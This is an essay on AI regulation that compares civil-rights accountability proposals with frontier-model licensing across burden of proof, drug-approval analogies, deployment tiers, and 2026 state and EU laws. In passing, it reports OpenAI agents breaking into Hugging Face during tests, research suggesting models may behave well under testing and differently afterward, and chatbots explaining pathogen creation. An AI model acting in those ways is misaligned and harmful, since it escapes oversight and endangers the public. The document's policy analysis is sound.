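Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model would bring benefits worth 10 units but do harm worth 1,000 units if it went badly wrong. The best tests show only that the probability of this harm is between 0.2% and 3%, so the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is between 2 and 30 units. Release is worthwhile if the probability is below 1%, but nobody knows whether it is.

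The expected harm may be only 2, so the regulator cannot prove that the model is too dangerous, but it may also be 30, so the company cannot prove that the model is safe enough. The company therefore releases the model if the regulator has the burden of proof, and keeps it in the laboratory if the company has the burden.

The standard of proof can matter as much as who has to meet it. If every probability in the range is equally likely, there is a 71% chance that the true probability is above 1%. A regulator who bore the burden of proof would still win if she only had to show that the risk more likely than not outweighed the benefit, but she would probably lose if the law required clear and convincing evidence.

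Where the burden should fall depends partly on which mistake is worse. If the true probability of harm is 0.2%, refusing release loses a net benefit of 8. If it is 3%, allowing release causes a net loss of 20. With these numbers a wrong release is the worse mistake, which is a reason to put the burden on the company. But if the possible harm were 400 instead of 1,000, a wrong refusal would lose a net benefit of 9.2, while a wrong release would cause a net loss of only 2. This supports the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to reserve licences for models that might do very large-scale harm.

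Other reasons for putting the burden on companies do not depend on the size of the harm. Companies hold most of the evidence, as Derek Mobley's lawyers have found in their case against Workday, and can usually produce it more cheaply than anyone else. Accountable Tech and its partners add that enforcement agencies have too few resources to do the work. Fairness is another reason, since the company and its customers often get the benefit while a rejected job applicant, who never agreed to the risk, bears the harm.

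### Duties before and after release

Under the framework, the tests would vary with the product, since a hiring tool and a language model can do different kinds of harm. Before releasing either, a company would have to do the following:

- document how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms and how it proposes to reduce them;
- show that the system works as advertised;
- carry out any further tests or changes that regulators demand before approval.

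A public version of the documents would go into a federal database once the system had approval.

Every system would also have to respect the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the groups call "the floor, not the ceiling." For hiring software, the Blueprint's five parts would mean roughly that the software identifies people who can do the job, does not discriminate, and respects applicants' privacy. Applicants would also learn that software was assessing them and why it scored them as it did, and they could ask for a person instead.

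After release, the company would have to assess the system's effects on civil rights and privacy every year and have independent auditors check the results. It would also have to report serious risks quickly and give users an easy way to complain.

The groups took drug approval as their guide. A drug company screens thousands of compounds, tests a few on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to try one on people. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter the three phases of human trials is approved. The company must then label the drug, watch for side effects and apply again before making any significant change. It is liable for harm if it neglects these duties, but not if a doctor prescribes the drug carelessly. Accountable Tech and its partners add that the comparison is "not necessarily a call for" an FDA for AI, and that rules for AI would have to be faster and more flexible.

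The groups don't name the agency that would judge the evidence or say how strong it must be, beyond requiring that companies have "provably accounted for" serious harms. They also don't say what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive, although the comparison with drug approval implies that the system would be refused. They cannot mean "not harmful" literally, because almost every effective drug harms some patients. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The groups describe that test favorably but do not include it in their own principle.

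### The four deployment tiers

Anderljung and colleagues address inconclusive evidence more fully. They suggest sorting frontier models into four tiers based on a risk assessment.

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely, even if people later enhance the model | Chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions from frontier rules |
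| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new insights | Release it, keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor it with particular care |
| Severe risk in some uses, but other uses are safe | Assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and a ban on certain uses |
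| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Assistant that can design a pathogen as dangerous as COVID-19 and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased and secure, and consider deleting it |

The developer would need strong evidence of safety to release a model without restrictions, but much less to release one with them. In the invented example, restrictions might halve the benefit to 5 and cut the probability of disaster to a tenth of its previous value. The expected harm would then be between 0.2 and 3. Even the highest estimate is below the benefit, so release would be worthwhile whoever carried the burden of proof.

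Less reassuringly, the model could later move to the safest tier if monitoring finds no clear evidence of severe risk after a period such as 12 months. A lack of evidence would then count in the developer's favour, although it might only mean that nobody had looked hard enough. OpenAI, for example, learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. Restrictions also help only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

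Who judges a system would depend on the regulatory scheme, not on the tiers. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator would decide whether the developer had met the safety standards. Under the milder schemes that Anderljung and colleagues discuss, the developer might choose the tier itself, with outside experts checking its work.

### Does drug approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Each part strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on rigorous tests because companies need the results to win approval, and a company that hopes to sell more drugs later has good reason to behave well now. Most of the cost comes from the tests, not the regulator's decision.

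Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions this approach needs to work, and find that frontier AI often fails to meet them. A drug is a fixed molecule, so researchers can pool results from a thousand patients. A model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. An unapproved model could also do harm if someone stole and used it, whereas a failed drug is harmless in storage. They therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs as well as for release.

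The break-ins of 2026 made this problem worse because the harm happened during tests. A law requiring more proof before release would have led to more such tests, though perhaps in more secure environments.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can count the cases in a trial. Nobody has a complete list of the disasters an AI model might cause, or reliable probabilities for the known ones. The 71% in the invented example came from assuming that every probability between 0.2% and 3% was equally likely. Another analyst might assume that equal ratios were equally likely, so that the probability was as likely to fall between 0.2% and 0.4% as between 1% and 2%. The chance that it exceeded 1% would then be 41%, and the regulator would lose. The tests would not show which assumption was right.

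Developers can test a model against hypothetical emergencies, as financial supervisors do with banks, but these tests miss emergencies that nobody anticipated. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that an advanced model might learn to behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

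Their conditions suit some present harms much better than they suit extreme risk. A hiring tool, for example, is an identifiable product that scores thousands of applicants, and a statistician can compare the results by race. But Carpenter and Ezell think approval probably works best in an industry with few firms, and a regulator of hiring software would have to oversee many vendors and all the employers who use their tools. A frontier regulator would oversee only a handful of companies, but nobody can measure their worst risks.

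The FDA already makes companies supply evidence before they sell medical devices that use narrow AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, report that it had authorised 950 medical devices using AI by August 2024, the first in 1995. However, most of these devices took a route that requires companies to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is much easier than showing that it is safe.

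Guha and colleagues doubt that the method would extend to general-purpose models. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how cars crash. But developers do not build a model like GPT-4 for any particular task, so a regulator has to set a standard without knowing how people will use it. Regulators would also have to decide which updates require a new licence. The FDA has begun to approve plans for limited future changes to some medical devices when it approves the devices themselves. This works for software that reads scans in a known setting, but a language model's setting can change quickly, for example from a hospital to a bank.

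Slow review is another obstacle. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, possibly because the agency was accepting weaker evidence. A language model could be out of date before even the shorter review ended. One study also estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion, far more than a small AI company could raise.

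Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the paper, is known for showing racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition, so these objections are more than industry resistance to regulation. A shorter version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), recommends that governments first collect reports of harmful incidents and supervise independent audits, so that officials learn more about the risks before they design a licence.

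The FDA's power to demand proof from companies developed over decades. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Companies still often fail to meet their duties after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. The framework's yearly assessments would need much firmer enforcement.

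Regulators may not have decades to learn how to govern AI. Carpenter and Ezell concede that a society might not recover from the worst outcomes in time to improve its rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion. They think American courts would probably let the government require approval before release. The main obstacles they expect are that only Congress can grant this power and that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

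### Proving a negative and choosing a measure of fairness

No number of tests can prove that a model will never do something dangerous. If testers ask a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen questions and get no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of its answers is harmful. But if the public asks 100 million questions a day, the chatbot could still give up to about 100,000 harmful answers daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the testers would need about 300 million harmless answers in a row. Even then, the result would hold only if the test questions resembled real ones, and people who attack chatbots look for questions that nobody has tried.

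A company can more easily prove that its product adds little to an existing danger than that it is harmless. Anderljung and colleagues apply this standard to dangerous capabilities, and Guha and colleagues used it to assess a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Non-scientists in a course there spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Their comparison was a fair reply to alarm about the chatbots of 2023, but we can learn little from it about the far more capable models of 2026. A company would have to repeat the comparison for every new model.

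Reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another. Suppose two groups, A and B, each send 1,000 applicants to an employer. In group A, 500 can do the job; in group B, 300 can. The employer's software passes exactly those 800 people. Group B's pass rate is then only 60% of group A's, well below the federal warning line of 80%. To pass 400 from each group, the software would have to reject 100 capable people from group A and accept 100 people from group B who cannot do the job.

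Real employers do not know for certain who can do a job, and they may rely on records distorted by past discrimination. The gap between the groups may then be smaller than it appears, and equal pass rates may be fairer than they look. A company cannot settle this by testing its software more thoroughly. Stanford HAI warns that putting terms such as "fairness" and "dangerous capabilities" into practice involves value judgements. If legislators demand proof of fairness without choosing a measure, each company will pick one that its product passes.

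### Who carries the burden in late 2026

A joint letter in October 2023 called for licensing in support of both agendas, but California, New York, Colorado and the European Union all passed weaker laws. The table compares these laws on the four questions. New York's and Colorado's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who produces evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | If it is inconclusive |
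|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer sets its own thresholds | The developer, though the attorney general can sue if it breaks its published rules | The developer may release the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer sets its own thresholds | The developer, under the eye of a state office and the attorney general | The developer may release the model |
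| EU duties for the largest general-purpose models | The developer | Risks must be acceptable by criteria the developer writes | The developer first, then the European Commission | The developer may release the model unless the Commission intervenes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The software's developer and the organisation that uses it | No test of safety or fairness | The attorney general checks the notices and records | The organisation may keep using the software |

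The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws on frontier models as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. California's law has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, though they carry out the assessments themselves. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

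New York came closer to a real test of safety. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Under the ban, the state would still have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, but the attorney general could have challenged a release that the developer had judged acceptable.

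The final RAISE Act covers models above the same computing threshold, and its fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to officials within 72 hours, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. People hurt by an incident may therefore not see the evidence that officials receive. Critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report a similar break-in on that ground.

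Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the state's RAISE Act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is doubtful that officials can check what companies tell them. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the act in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. Illinois has tried to work around the shortage of government staff by making frontier developers pay for a yearly independent third-party audit (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

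The EU's AI Act puts part of the burden of proof on developers. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market. A developer that disagrees has to supply the arguments, and the Commission can reject them. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

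When a company releases a model, the burden of proof shifts back to the regulator. A developer that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it writes and applies the criteria itself. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model, demand safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and restrict or withdraw a model where necessary. A model would therefore probably stay on the market if its evaluation were inconclusive.

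Colorado's law matters most to the accountability groups because it covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services. The state's first attempt, in 2024, came closer than any other American law to the framework's third principle. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and organisations that used such AI to assess its effects. A company that followed the prescribed steps was presumed to have taken reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that it had not.

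That act never took effect. Businesses objected to its risk management and impact assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). In May, the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as narrower.

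Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an accountant's job application in 2027 because software gave her a low score. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the employer must have told her that it used such software, and within 30 days of rejecting her it must explain in plain language what part the software played. She can ask which product it was and what kinds of personal data it used, and she can correct mistakes in the data, though not the score itself. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and must not simply defer to its output. But the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

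Neither the employer nor the vendor ever has to prove that the software is fair. The accountant gets an explanation of her own case, but not the other applicants' scores, which she would need to show discrimination. She also cannot sue under the new law, which only the attorney general can enforce. 葉 reports that until 2030 companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was deliberate or repeated. If she sues under older discrimination law and wins, the court will divide responsibility between the vendor and the employer by their share of the fault.

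Officials were still writing the detailed rules in the autumn, and at a hearing on 26 October EPIC asked the state to strengthen them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to have at least a year to comply after the final rules came out. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise does not bind the office later.

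## Where the two sets of proposals agreed and differed

The two main texts of 2023 focused on different kinds of AI. The July white paper by Anderljung and colleagues dealt with the largest models, as California's law does. The zero-trust framework that Accountable Tech and its partners published in August dealt more with software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, as Colorado's law does. The white paper is several times as long, so the framework may omit some topics for lack of space.

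| | Accountable Tech and partners | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Selling a large-scale AI model or an automated decision system; basic principles cover all AI | Building a highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous, perhaps one above 10^26 operations |
| Which harms count | Discrimination, loss of privacy, scams, election manipulation, lost jobs, environmental costs, concentrated power | Severe harm to public safety, through weapons, cyberattacks, mass disinformation or loss of control |
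| What the company must show before release | How it looked for foreseeable harms and will reduce them; that the product obeys the law and works as advertised | Which dangerous capabilities the model has and how controllable it is |
| Who checks | Unnamed regulators before release, independent auditors afterwards | Outside experts, plus an unnamed authority under the stricter options |
| What happens under uncertainty | Not stated; the comparison with drugs implies refusal | Release with closer monitoring and tighter control of the weights |
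| Duties after release | Yearly civil-rights and privacy assessments, audits, a complaints channel, reports of serious risks | Light reassessment perhaps every three months and before big updates, incident reports, ability to withdraw the model |
| Outright bans | Several uses of AI and most reuse of personal data | No banned uses, but no release if safeguards cannot contain a severe risk |
| Market structure | Dominant cloud companies may not own large commercial AI | Subsidies for small developers, powers against abuse of dominance |
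| Role of existing law | Enforce it at once, before writing new rules | Keep it in force and explain how it applies to frontier models |

Most of the differences come from what triggers regulation. Anderljung and colleagues base it on what a model might be able to do, while Accountable Tech and its partners base it on what a company sells and whom it affects.

The lists of harms overlap more than the disputes of 2023 suggest. Anderljung and colleagues include persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader among the dangerous capabilities, and Accountable Tech and its partners begin their list of near-term harms with election manipulation and scams. Accountable Tech and its partners also mention existential risk as one reason to look at how governments regulate drugs.

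### A résumé screener

Under the framework, a vendor selling employers software that ranks job applications would first have to comply with the bans. The software could not reject anyone without a person's involvement or analyse applicants' faces in video interviews. The vendor would then have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee, such as lower scores for women who had taken time off to raise children, and say how it would reduce them. It would also have to show that the ranking identifies people who can do the job. A regulator could demand more tests before approving the product.

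It is unclear which regulator that would be. The groups did not endorse a new one, and the EEOC can sue over discriminatory software but has no power to approve it before it is used. Unless Congress gave some agency that power, officials and plaintiffs could stop the screening software only after it had begun rejecting people.

The frontier proposals would require nothing of the vendor, and no frontier regulator could stop the sale. The screener is a narrow system that takes far less than 10^26 operations to train. Building it on a frontier model would change little, because that model's developer would have to assess the model for dangerous capabilities, which do not include ranking job applicants. Anderljung and colleagues write that restrictions from other AI law "could and should continue to apply" even to models in their safest tier. They leave room for a law on hiring software but do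 not propose one, so the framework is far stricter on the screener.

### A general-purpose chatbot

Accountable Tech and its partners name general-purpose language models among the products that need proof before release, alongside hiring software and tools for spotting early signs of disease. A chatbot's developer would have to account for false answers, bias and leaks of personal data before release. After launch, the developer would have to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, explain the system's main parameters in an accessible way, and follow standards for labelling generated media.

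The rules would also limit who could own the chatbot. Google could not own Gemini, regardless of the test results, because it runs one of the three dominant cloud businesses. Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

Under the frontier proposals, a developer's duties depend on the model's size. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted the 2023 version of ChatGPT, although Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was probably not enough even for that year's best foundation models. The leading chatbots of 2026 are almost certainly above the threshold, so their developers would have to meet all four safety standards. A licensing authority could refuse to allow a release, but under voluntary certification only the developer could stop it.

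The framework is stricter about what a chatbot does to its ordinary users, while the frontier proposals are stricter about the model behind it, because a development licence could require developers to get permission before training and to protect the model against theft. Accountable Tech and its partners do not mention stolen or published weights. This is a gap, since someone with a copy of the weights can run the chatbot without any of the audits or notices the framework requires.

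### A model that could help design a pathogen

Anderljung and colleagues wrote their standards with this kind of model in mind. The developer would test whether the model gives people significantly more help making a pathogen than other sources do, and would have outside experts test it too. Depending on which of four deployment tiers the model fell into, the developer would either release it with restrictions or withhold it and keep it secure. If it was withheld, a regulator might have to approve further experiments. They also wanted companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, in case such a capability spread anyway.

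They left open which agency could stop a release. In January 2024, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek suggested a new federal body, possibly inside the Commerce Department. They noted that it was unclear whether the government could intervene if the department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

Under the framework, the company would have to prove that the model was not harmful. Accountable Tech and its partners specify no test for this rule, although it looks like the harshest in either text, since a model that helps people design pathogens could hardly meet it. They do not say how a company should measure the help a model gives, how much would be too much, or who would be competent to check. The closest they come is a hypothetical chatbot "providing a deadly recipe", in a passage about liability after the event. A regulator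 could set the tests itself, because the framework covers all reasonably foreseeable harms and lets regulators demand extra tests, but it would probably have to borrow them from people who work on frontier risk.

The framework's public database of documentation would help a researcher who studies hiring software, but if the documentation were carelessly edited, an attacker could learn from it which dangerous questions the model had answered. Anderljung and colleagues warn about the danger of spreading such information, and they would let outside testers report to a regulator instead of the public.

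On paper, the framework is therefore stricter about whether the developer may release the model. In practice, the frontier proposals would probably constrain the developer more, because they specify what to test and what to do with a model that is too dangerous to release.

Neither text clearly covers a smaller program trained only to make viruses more virulent. It is not a foundation model, so it falls outside the frontier definition. Anderljung and colleagues thought existing laws should already cover anyone who deliberately builds such a tool, and that if they did not, changing them would be "appropriate and urgent". The framework's pre-release requirements apply to large-scale models and automated decision systems, and this program is neither. Only the framework's general demand that all AI be safe and effective would cover it.

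### Agreement in substance and agreement in wording

Both texts reject self-regulation as insufficient. Both would require companies to assess their products before release, let outsiders examine them, and continue to monitor them after release.

Miles Brundage, who co-authored the white paper while working at OpenAI, announced a new institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier models. Fortune (2026) summarised its founding idea as a ban on companies grading their own homework. Accountable Tech and its partners had made much the same complaint about internal audits.

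But the two sides want auditors to look for different things. The framework's auditors would look for damage to civil rights and privacy. The experts Anderljung and colleagues describe would try to make a model do something dangerous, preferably before release. These audits can require different expertise, since a statistician who can find bias in hiring software may know nothing about virology. A law could therefore require an "independent audit" that satisfied one side but that the other thought worthless.

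The word "safety" causes more confusion. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering, including "red-teaming" and "safety case", and removed much of their meaning. Engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings. Khlaaf and Myers West say that people in AI often confuse safety with alignment, which means getting a model to do what humans intend. If an employer tells a hiring tool to reject women over 50 and it does so every time, the tool is perfectly controllable as Anderljung and colleagues define the term, even though what it does is illegal.

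The two sides also use similar language about the burden of proof. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in 2024 that companies should have to prove their products "safe enough", and that it would be inappropriate to allow everything unless a regulator proved it unsafe. Their position is very close to the framework's third principle, but it covers only the riskiest systems. A rule with that scope would not help a job applicant rejected by software it doesn't cover.

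Such misunderstandings may last because researchers in the two fields rarely discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, only 59 as serious attempts to connect the fields, and 32 as outright confrontation. The 95.4% figure is too high as a measure of hostility, since a paper about measuring fairness can be classed as disengaged simply because it keeps to its subject. They also found that researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

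### The April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI

Some of the people behind the two texts had signed the same document a few months before, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023). The signatories, led by the AI Now Institute and Gebru's organisation, DAIR, asked the European Union to put duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models.

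The European Commission's draft of the AI Act attached its main duties to high-risk uses, so they largely did not apply to a model with no particular purpose. The member states' governments had proposed some duties for developers, but a developer could avoid these by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

One example Kak and colleagues gave was résumé screening. A vendor that adapts another company's model to sort applications usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it may be unable to remove a bias that came from that data. The developer profits from the product but leaves the vendor to answer for it. Kak and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to examine developers' data, design choices and tests, and wanted models to undergo "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release. Mehtab Khan, who co-wrote the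 brief, gave a different example in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. If a company built a model that could imitate musicians, regulators could ask where the company got its data and whether it had complied with the licensing terms.

The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and organisations that signed the brief alongside its authors. They included Ben Winters of EPIC; Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Jess Whittlestone, three of the July white paper's authors; and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement about six weeks later. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also signed, then argued against licensing in June.

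Both the accountability groups and the frontier camp therefore wanted regulation to cover AI models themselves, not only their uses. IBM, by contrast, asked the Senate in May to regulate only uses. The two camps had similar reasons. Kak and colleagues argued that the law must reach the company that builds a general-purpose model because nobody can foresee every use of it. Anderljung and colleagues reached the same conclusion because nobody can foresee every capability.

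The two sets of proposals differed on how many developers to cover. The brief defined general-purpose AI broadly enough to include face recognition and statistical models that allocate welfare benefits. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately avoided the term and described frontier models as a narrower class. Kak and colleagues were also more sceptical of tests. They thought researchers had no settled way to evaluate such models, and feared that a law endorsing narrow benchmarks would produce a "superficial checkbox exercise", a phrase Myers West also used about licences.

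The EU gave each camp part of what it wanted. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025), and the heaviest duties apply only to the largest models.

### Differences of value, fact and strategy

Better evidence would settle only some of the remaining disputes, because others are about values. The deepest of these is over how to compare many separate injuries with one catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, to distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a given year, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once.

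Accountable Tech and its partners are closer to putting individual risk first, and Anderljung and colleagues are closer to putting societal risk first. For example, one system might kill ten people a year, all from the same group of 1,000 workers, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people in a country of 300 million. Both kill ten people a year on average, but each worker faces a 1% chance of death every year, and each citizen a chance of 1 in 30 million. Someone who cares mostly about individual risk would deal with the first system first, someone who cares mostly about societal risk would start with the second, and no experiment could show that either is mistaken.

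Khlaaf and Myers West also associate a heavy emphasis on societal risk with autocracies and armies. This is unfair to the frontier proposals because, as they accept, democracies use both measures. Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about who should choose the acceptable level of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the danger and leave that choice to others. Anderljung and Korinek said in 2024 that AI companies were making such choices themselves, and that governments, outside experts and the people affected would eventually have to take part.

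Other disputes are about facts. The break-ins of 2026 support Anderljung and colleagues on how soon models become dangerous, while Mobley's long lawsuit counts against Accountable Tech and its partners on how quickly agencies can act under existing law. There is little direct evidence on whether frontier licences would entrench OpenAI, because neither the United States nor the EU has introduced them.

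Even where the two groups shared values and facts, they could choose different strategies because they worried about different government failures. Anderljung and colleagues worried that governments would lock in the wrong rules too early, or abuse the power to decide who may build advanced AI, so they wanted standards that regulators could keep revising. Accountable Tech and its partners worried more about delay and lobbying, so they preferred bans that left little to negotiate. Both kinds of failure could occur in the same country.

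The groups' resistance to frontier rules was at least partly strategic, because one of them later supported such a rule. In June 2025, Accountable Tech (2025) praised New York's RAISE bill, which would require the largest developers to have a safety plan against dangers such as bioweapons. That month, EPIC (2025) welcomed the state senate's vote for a separate bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. That bill would cover the résumé screener.

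## Attempts to combine the two agendas, 2023 to 2026

New York's legislators addressed bioweapons and automated hiring in separate bills in June 2025. Others had been trying since 2023 to cover both kinds of harm in one text, because they thought largely the same rules would help against both.

### Three proposals from 2023

The organisers of the extinction statement tried first. In June 2023, soon after publishing it, they endorsed three policies that other people had already proposed for present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page note, sets them out:

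- legal liability for AI harms, which developers could not escape with a standard disclaimer;
- scrutiny of how companies develop general-purpose models, including their choice of training data;
- human oversight, so that somebody can override a high-risk system.

The first two come with quotations from the April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, and the third comes from the EU's draft AI Act.

The centre gave a reason from each agenda for its policies. It argued that scrutiny of training data, for example, would help combat bias, might prevent goal misspecification (in which developers train a system to pursue something other than what they meant), and would slow research on more capable AI. One law can have several purposes, but these call for different inspections. An inspector looking for bias would check whose résumés were in the data, while one looking for misspecified goals would check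 which behaviour the developer had rewarded.

The note contains none of the measures that distinguished the frontier proposals, such as a licence or a test for dangerous capabilities. The centre also left out the accountability groups' demands on privacy, pay and market power. It promised separate recommendations on future harms, so it had endorsed part of the other side's programme without merging the two agendas.

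Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley tried to combine the two agendas in September 2023. The outline from Blumenthal's office proposes licences for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models used in high-risk situations, such as face recognition. The licences would therefore have covered the kind of model that Altman had told the senators did not need a licensing agency, and the kind of face recognition software that led police to Porcha Woodruff.

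An independent body would license developers that had programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. It would also monitor AI's effects on employment. The senators adopted several of the accountability groups' ideas:

- People could sue over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms.
- Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI.
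- People would learn when AI had made a decision against them, and could ask for a human review.
- The public could search a database of models and incidents.

The right to sue would have gone some way towards answering Sarah Myers West's fear that a licence would shield its holder from liability.

Blumenthal and Hawley did not propose to separate cloud computing from AI, and they offered consumers "control" over their personal data, whereas the zero-trust framework would have forbidden most reuse of it. They also left out the frontier side's tests. A developer would need a testing programme, but the outline does not specify which results would lose it the licence.

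The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the plan at a hearing, and noted that the details still needed work. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* asked for specific criteria for deciding which high-risk systems need a licence, and suggested starting with a set of thresholds. A threshold based on computing power would work for GPT-4 but not for face recognition.

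Two years later, the senators divided their combined agenda between two bills. In July 2025 they introduced a bill on the personal data that companies use to train AI. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that in September they introduced another, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would owe $1 million a day. The September bill mentions risks to civil liberties, but its threshold excludes face recognition and most hiring software.

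The third proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigned against biased algorithms. Their *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to eight members of Congress dated 25 October 2023, supported a licensing regime like the senators' but divided it into tiers. The regime would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

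The two organisations also wanted the developer of an advanced system to have to prove that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This may be the most demanding standard anyone proposed in 2023. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could hardly prove that it was fair in every use, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict. The letter does not specify which measure the regulator would use.

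The body they chose as a model, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not license cars either. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency tests some vehicles and can order recalls. The letter does not include bans on particular uses, limits on personal data or a plan for enforcing existing law in the meantime.

### President Biden's executive order

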